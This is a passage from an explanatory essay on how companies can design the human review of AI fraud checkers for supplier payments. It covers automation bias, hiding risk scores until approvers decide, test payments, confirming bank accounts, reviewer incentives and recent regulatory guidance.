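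Part of that gain may have come from giving the models more examples of fraud. In an offline test on the company's main model, repeating real frauds in the training data raised the catch rate by 1.1 points, while adding artificial ones raised it by 1.6. A month is also too short to show whether criminals would adapt again.

Retraining depends on someone discovering and labelling the new frauds. Until a supplier complains about a redirected invoice, the records show the payment as legitimate, and a model trained on those records would treat similar payments as safe.

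Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. Jagtiani and colleagues warn that models trained on the same history can all miss the same new fraud. In FraudBench, the combination of several models scored 0.030 on online payments under the realistic restrictions, compared with 0.412 for the neural network.

A better option is to use information that the fraudster can't easily change. A fraudster can fake a perfect invoice from the packaging supplier, but would find it much harder to make the bank's records show that the supplier owns the fraudster's account, or to give that account years of payments from the supplier's other customers. The small loss on online payments in FraudBench supports this approach, although the experiment didn't include account ownership or network history. These signals can still fail, because an account with a clean history may belong to someone who has only just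 started working with criminals, and an honest supplier's new account has no history.

Jagtiani and colleagues report that British cases of authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves, fell by 20% in 2024 after banks invested in detecting and interrupting suspicious payments. Losses fell by only 2%, to just over £450 million, so the average loss per case rose by more than a fifth. Banks may have become better at stopping small frauds than large ones, or criminals may have moved to larger targets. These totals aren't enough to tell which happened, or how much of the fall was due to AI.

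Criminals can also study human approvers, learning who approves payments, when the chief executive is travelling and which excuses work. The alleged $129 million scheme included a script for answering an employee's doubts. A trick that fools one approver may fail on the next, whereas a weakness in a vendor's model may expose every company that uses it. But the vendor can also correct the model for all its customers at once, while each company has to warn its own approvers about a new trick and hope they remember it.

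## The case that the design of the approval process decides the outcome

People who hold the third view argue that the same AI checker can help or harm, depending on who sees its verdict, when they see it and who is held responsible for missed fraud.

Two hypothetical companies each have two payment approvers. Each approver used to catch half of all frauds, and together they caught 75%. Both companies buy a model that flags 60% of frauds. The first company shows a risk score at the top of every payment. Its approvers refuse 80% of the frauds that the model flags, but they trust low scores so much that each catches only 15% of the rest. At the second company, approvers decide without seeing the score. They are slightly less careful because they know a model will check after them, so each catches 45%. The model then holds suspicious payments until a reviewer has phoned the payee, and reviewers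 stop 95% of the frauds it holds.

The first company now stops 59% of frauds, which is worse than before. The second stops 87%, provided the model is as good at finding the frauds the approvers missed as it is at finding others.

These numbers come from assuming that people behave as the third view predicts, so they can't prove that view. It has some experimental support, since busy inspectors checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts. But a company has to choose particular measures, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

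### Judging the payment before seeing the score

An approver who has just seen an AI fraud score of 3 out of 100 will find it hard to judge the payment independently. A company can hide the score until the approver has entered a decision, then send the payment to a reviewer if the decision and the score conflict.

The evidence comes from other kinds of inspection. Besides the experiments on blinded checks, Cymek mentions a study of radiologists in which second readers were slightly better at detection when they didn't know the first reader's diagnosis, but also raised slightly more false alarms. The Swedish breast-screening trial also hid the AI's marks at first, but it didn't test what difference that made.

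The card-fraud analysts decided faster when they could see the score, so hiding it slows reviews. A company might therefore hide it only for its largest payments.

A bigger problem is that the approver may have nothing to base a judgment on. The colleague who releases the weekly batch sees so little of each request that they will approve every one, because that is nearly always right. A specific question, such as who confirmed this account and how, is harder to answer without checking.

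### Flags without a "safe" label

Taking the green "verified" mark off unflagged payments removes only part of the false reassurance. Approvers who know that the checker screens every payment will still treat the absence of a flag as a good sign, and they will usually be right because unflagged frauds are so rare. To give approvers a reason for doubt, the company would have to pick some unflagged payments at random for a full check.

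The content of a warning may matter too. In the hiring study that BrainFacts describes, showing people ratings on several factors instead of one overall score helped reduce automation bias. The equivalent for a payment would be showing "bank account changed six days ago" instead of a score of "11 out of 100".

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose that the display should also reflect the cost of each mistake. If *C*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a missed attack, a person should investigate when the probability of an attack is at least

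*C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, it is worth acting on an alert when the chance that it is real exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. In a simulation of security alerts, a display that recommended action at this threshold led to far lower losses than one that showed a raw confidence score. But the simulation included no human participants. The researchers assumed that analysts who saw the raw score would act only above 70%, and a rule that acts at 9% will naturally miss fewer attacks.

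The formula is still useful for deciding what to show. With the earlier costs of $20 for a call and $48,000 for a missed fraud, the threshold is about 0.04%. The redirected invoice's score of 11 out of 100 was more than 250 times that threshold. An approver could easily take 11 for a low score, so "Phone the supplier" would be a better message.

However, applying such a low threshold literally could mean thousands of calls and a new source of alert fatigue. Hiding low scores also has a drawback, because the card-fraud analysts in the larger experiment turned away fewer honest customers when they saw the score. False alarms do less harm with supplier payments, though.

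### Feedback and test payments

In the laboratory, people who shared a monitoring task worked harder when they expected feedback on their own performance. A payment approver can't get much feedback from real frauds, which are rare and may take months to discover.

Airport baggage scanners add fake images of weapons and other threats to the X-rays. Cymek describes this measure, called threat image projection, as a way to improve detection of real threats, which are extremely rare. A company could similarly plant test payments among real ones and tell each approver which ones they caught.

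Leigh Coney, a consultant whose paper is discussed in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026), recommends planting errors in AI output and sharing the results anonymously with the team. Anonymity spares people embarrassment, but in the laboratory, the benefit came from individual feedback, so approvers should also get their own results in private.

One test a week would give each approver about 50 a year. If an approver caught half of them, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. For a team of four, with 200 tests, it would be about 7 points, so the company could detect a drop in the team's catch rate from 50% to 30%, which it could never do from real frauds.

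Test payments probably won't reduce the low-prevalence effect much. One test in 1,000 payments is a rate of 0.1%. People did worst in Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment at the lowest rate, 1%, which is still ten times higher. To reach the experiment's 5% rate, the company would have to plant about 50 tests a week for each approver.

Testing approvers with fake fraudulent payments takes staff time, and the software must block any that they approve. Approvers may also learn to recognise the tests. Even realistic tests imitate known frauds, so a team that catches 90% of the tests could still miss a new kind of fraud.

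### Rotating reviewers

Coney also recommends rotating AI reviews among teams, naming an "AI skeptic" each week to look for errors, and occasionally bringing in outside experts, who lack "the familiarity that breeds complacency". This is a consultant's advice, not the result of a trial. Rotation also makes insider theft harder, because a dishonest employee can't count on the same colleague to approve every payment.

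But familiarity also helps people catch fraud. Unlike a newcomer, a clerk who has dealt with the packaging supplier for years may notice that an email doesn't sound like the usual contact. A sensible compromise is to rotate the people who release batches, since they know little about any supplier, and leave the department manager in place.

### Confirming the bank account

An outside criminal has to get the money into an account that they or an accomplice control, so most of these frauds involve a new payee or changed bank details, whatever story comes with the request. A company can confirm every new account before paying into it, regardless of the AI checker's score, so nobody has to notice anything odd.

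Treasury staff rate a phone call to a known number as their most effective control. This rating is an opinion rather than a measured catch rate, but it is about payments, unlike most of the evidence on the other measures. The failures they reported, such as calling the number in the fraudster's email, suggest how to improve the control. Software can refuse new payment details until someone has recorded a confirmation, and can offer only phone numbers that were on file before the request.

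Voice cloning makes it matter more who places the call. The United Arab Emirates case that Jagtiani and colleagues describe suggests that recognising a voice is poor evidence of identity. If an employee calls a number already on file, a criminal needs control of that phone line as well as a convincing voice.

A new supplier has no phone number on file, so staff have to find one independently of the supplier's email. They can also use an account-ownership check, as the US Treasury now does. That check may raise false alarms about honest suppliers whose trading name differs from their legal name, and it won't catch a real supplier that sends fraudulent invoices. Both checks take time and can delay payment.

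### Choosing and paying reviewers

The people doing the review may matter as much as the procedure. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and they scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong.

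A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. The more sceptical participants found more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so sceptical people may have differed in some other way that helped them.

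A company should therefore be wary of staffing its review team entirely with people who campaigned to buy the AI checker. The result is too weak to justify screening job applicants for scepticism, and a team of sceptics might hold up too many legitimate payments. The result also does not show that Coney's weekly "AI skeptic" would work, because a person given that title for a week may not become more sceptical.

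Half of the participants could win a bonus for accuracy, but the chance of a bonus had no consistent effect. The bonus was only £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, and only the most accurate 10% received it, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person, less than 4% of their pay. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or that people were already doing their best. The experiment is a reason not to rely on small bonuses, but it doesn't show how reviewers would respond if their salary or job depended on accuracy.

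Rewards for speed may be a bigger problem. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, told American Banker that people paid to speed through a process will probably defer to the AI. If so, a company might gain more by dropping a target for payments released per hour than by adding a bonus for accuracy.

The experiment's most useful result for process design is that participants rejected fewer figures when rejecting one took more work. Some had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to reject it. The first group missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). That difference disappeared in the fuller statistical model.

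If approving a payment takes one click but questioning it means filling in a form and phoning the supplier, approvers will probably question fewer payments. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the AI's output and another correct it. A company could let approvers raise a doubt with one click and have a reviewer phone the supplier.

The researchers also varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, but this didn't change how people judged the rest. So a few early mistakes by an AI checker may not make approvers more careful. Test payments may have no effect unless approvers get feedback on them, which this experiment didn't examine.

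Unlike payment approval, the task involved only ten tables, had errors in more than half of the scored figures, and included no criminal trying to deceive anyone. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed. People caught 82% of errors such as mistyped digits but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules, which suggests that motivation alone isn't enough. Approvers may likewise need to be taught what counts as good evidence that an account belongs to a supplier.

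### One invoice with these measures in place

Suppose the food manufacturer makes 100,000 payments a year, and the packaging supplier emails to say that it has changed banks.

After the clerk enters the new account number, the software blocks payments to it until a second employee has called the supplier's usual contact on the phone number already on file, run an account-ownership check and recorded both results.

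When the $48,000 invoice arrives, the department manager confirms the order. The AI checker scores the payment, but neither approver sees the result yet. Because the payment is among the company's largest, the second approver has to state who confirmed the new account and how. After both approve, the checker's flag appears, with the new account given as the reason. A reviewer who is not one of the approvers reads the record of the call confirming the account and releases the payment. If the record is missing or lists a phone number taken from the email, the reviewer calls again.

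The company also picks one unflagged payment each working day for a full check and gives each of its four approvers one test payment a week. The table shows the time this would take under invented but plausible assumptions.

| Measure | Cases a year | Minutes each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming new or changed accounts | 500 | 30 | 250 |
| Reviewing flagged payments | 1,018 | 30 | 509 |
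| Answering a question before seeing the flag | 5,000 | 1 | 83 |
| Fully checking random unflagged payments | 250 | 30 | 125 |
| Preparing and discussing test payments | 200 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | | | 1,067 |

That averages about 38 seconds per payment across all 100,000. At $40 an hour, the time costs about $43,000 a year, less than the loss from one redirected invoice. The actual cost would be lower because many flagged payments go to accounts that staff have already confirmed.

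If one in ten of the confirmations, reviews and random checks runs past the bank's cut-off time, and each late one delays a payment, about 177 payments a year will be late. That is three or four a week, or fewer than 1 in 500 payments. Suppliers that report a new account well before their next invoice is due won't notice any delay.

These measures would help most if the AI checker got worse. Suppose criminals change their methods and its catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, so that it misses 10 of the year's 20 frauds instead of 2. If all ten depend on a new account, and staff confirm nine out of ten new accounts properly, only about one fraud reaches the approvers. A company that relied on the checker to decide which accounts to confirm wouldn't have this protection.

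### What rules and official guidance ask for

Official guidance supports human review but leaves most of these choices to companies. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, proposed 12 "sound practices" for AI. The FSB (2026) stated that they are not an international standard, but the law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects them to influence supervisors.

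The draft called for human approval of high-risk actions by AI agents, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* adds that the draft gave two-person authorisation as an alternative, and also called for restricted access to payment systems and a record of every transaction an agent makes.

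These proposals concern AI that makes payments itself, so they apply most directly to a checker that can clear payments without a person. Even for such a checker, a threshold based only on the amount would be a weak safeguard. If a company set it at $50,000, the redirected $48,000 invoice would need no human approval. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the final guidance of October 2026 calls for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. A company could treat any new bank account as such a trigger.

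It matters who or what triggers a human review. In a response to the draft, Shankar S objected that the FSB's list of oversight models didn't cover whether the oversight was independent of the system it oversees. In one of the FSB's examples, a person steps in when the AI's confidence is low. That arrangement would miss a fraudulent payment that the AI confidently judged legitimate, which is when a second opinion is most valuable.

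The draft also accepted that people can't review every decision an AI agent makes. The Asian Banker describes a bank that moved human review earlier in the process. Its AI agent proposes fraud-detection rules, and the fraud team approves each one before it takes effect. The system reportedly helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in six months. Other changes may have contributed, but the arrangement is attractive because reviewers make a few important decisions instead of thousands of nearly identical ones.

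Nacha, which writes the rules for ACH, the US network for electronic bank-to-bank payments, introduced fraud-monitoring rules in two stages during 2026. They require banks, and businesses that send ACH payments, to have risk-based procedures reasonably intended to identify fraudulent payments. The rules cover payments authorised under "false pretenses", for example because a criminal lied about who owned the receiving account, and so include redirected supplier invoices. They don't require an AI checker or a phone call, and they don't apply to wire transfers.

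The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that human overseers can remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which it calls automation bias. The Act lists judging individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so a checker for supplier payments will normally fall outside this requirement. Awareness would be a modest safeguard anyway, because training people about automation bias did not stop their errors of omission.

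Some regulators doubt that putting a person in the loop is enough. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider retaining overall accountability more important. For payments, this would mean giving a named manager responsibility for the frauds that the whole process misses and the authority to change that process.

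### What survives a busy Friday

Sceptics reply that companies will adopt these measures and then stop following them. Some evidence from hospitals supports this view. Cymek cites interview studies which reported that staff neglected the second check of medication doses under time pressure and tended to defer to authority. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but payment approvers also work to deadlines and may do the same.

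Bankers have similar worries. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals, reported by American Banker, 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, making it the most common answer. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank, said AI output had become so good that "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should". Patrick Hall of George Washington University pointed to cost. If an AI prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours verifying them, the company saves nothing and will be tempted to cut the verification.

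The objection is strongest against measures that rely on people paying attention. An approver in a hurry can copy last week's answer to the question about a new account, and a manager can postpone the feedback meeting or cancel the test payments to save money. A software block on unconfirmed accounts is more reliable because someone has to act to get around it.

Someone will be able to override that block, though, and a criminal posing as an impatient chief executive will ask them to do it. The company can require a second person to approve each override, and track how many happen and when. If most overrides come in the hour before the bank's cut-off, staff are probably skipping the phone call when they are busiest.
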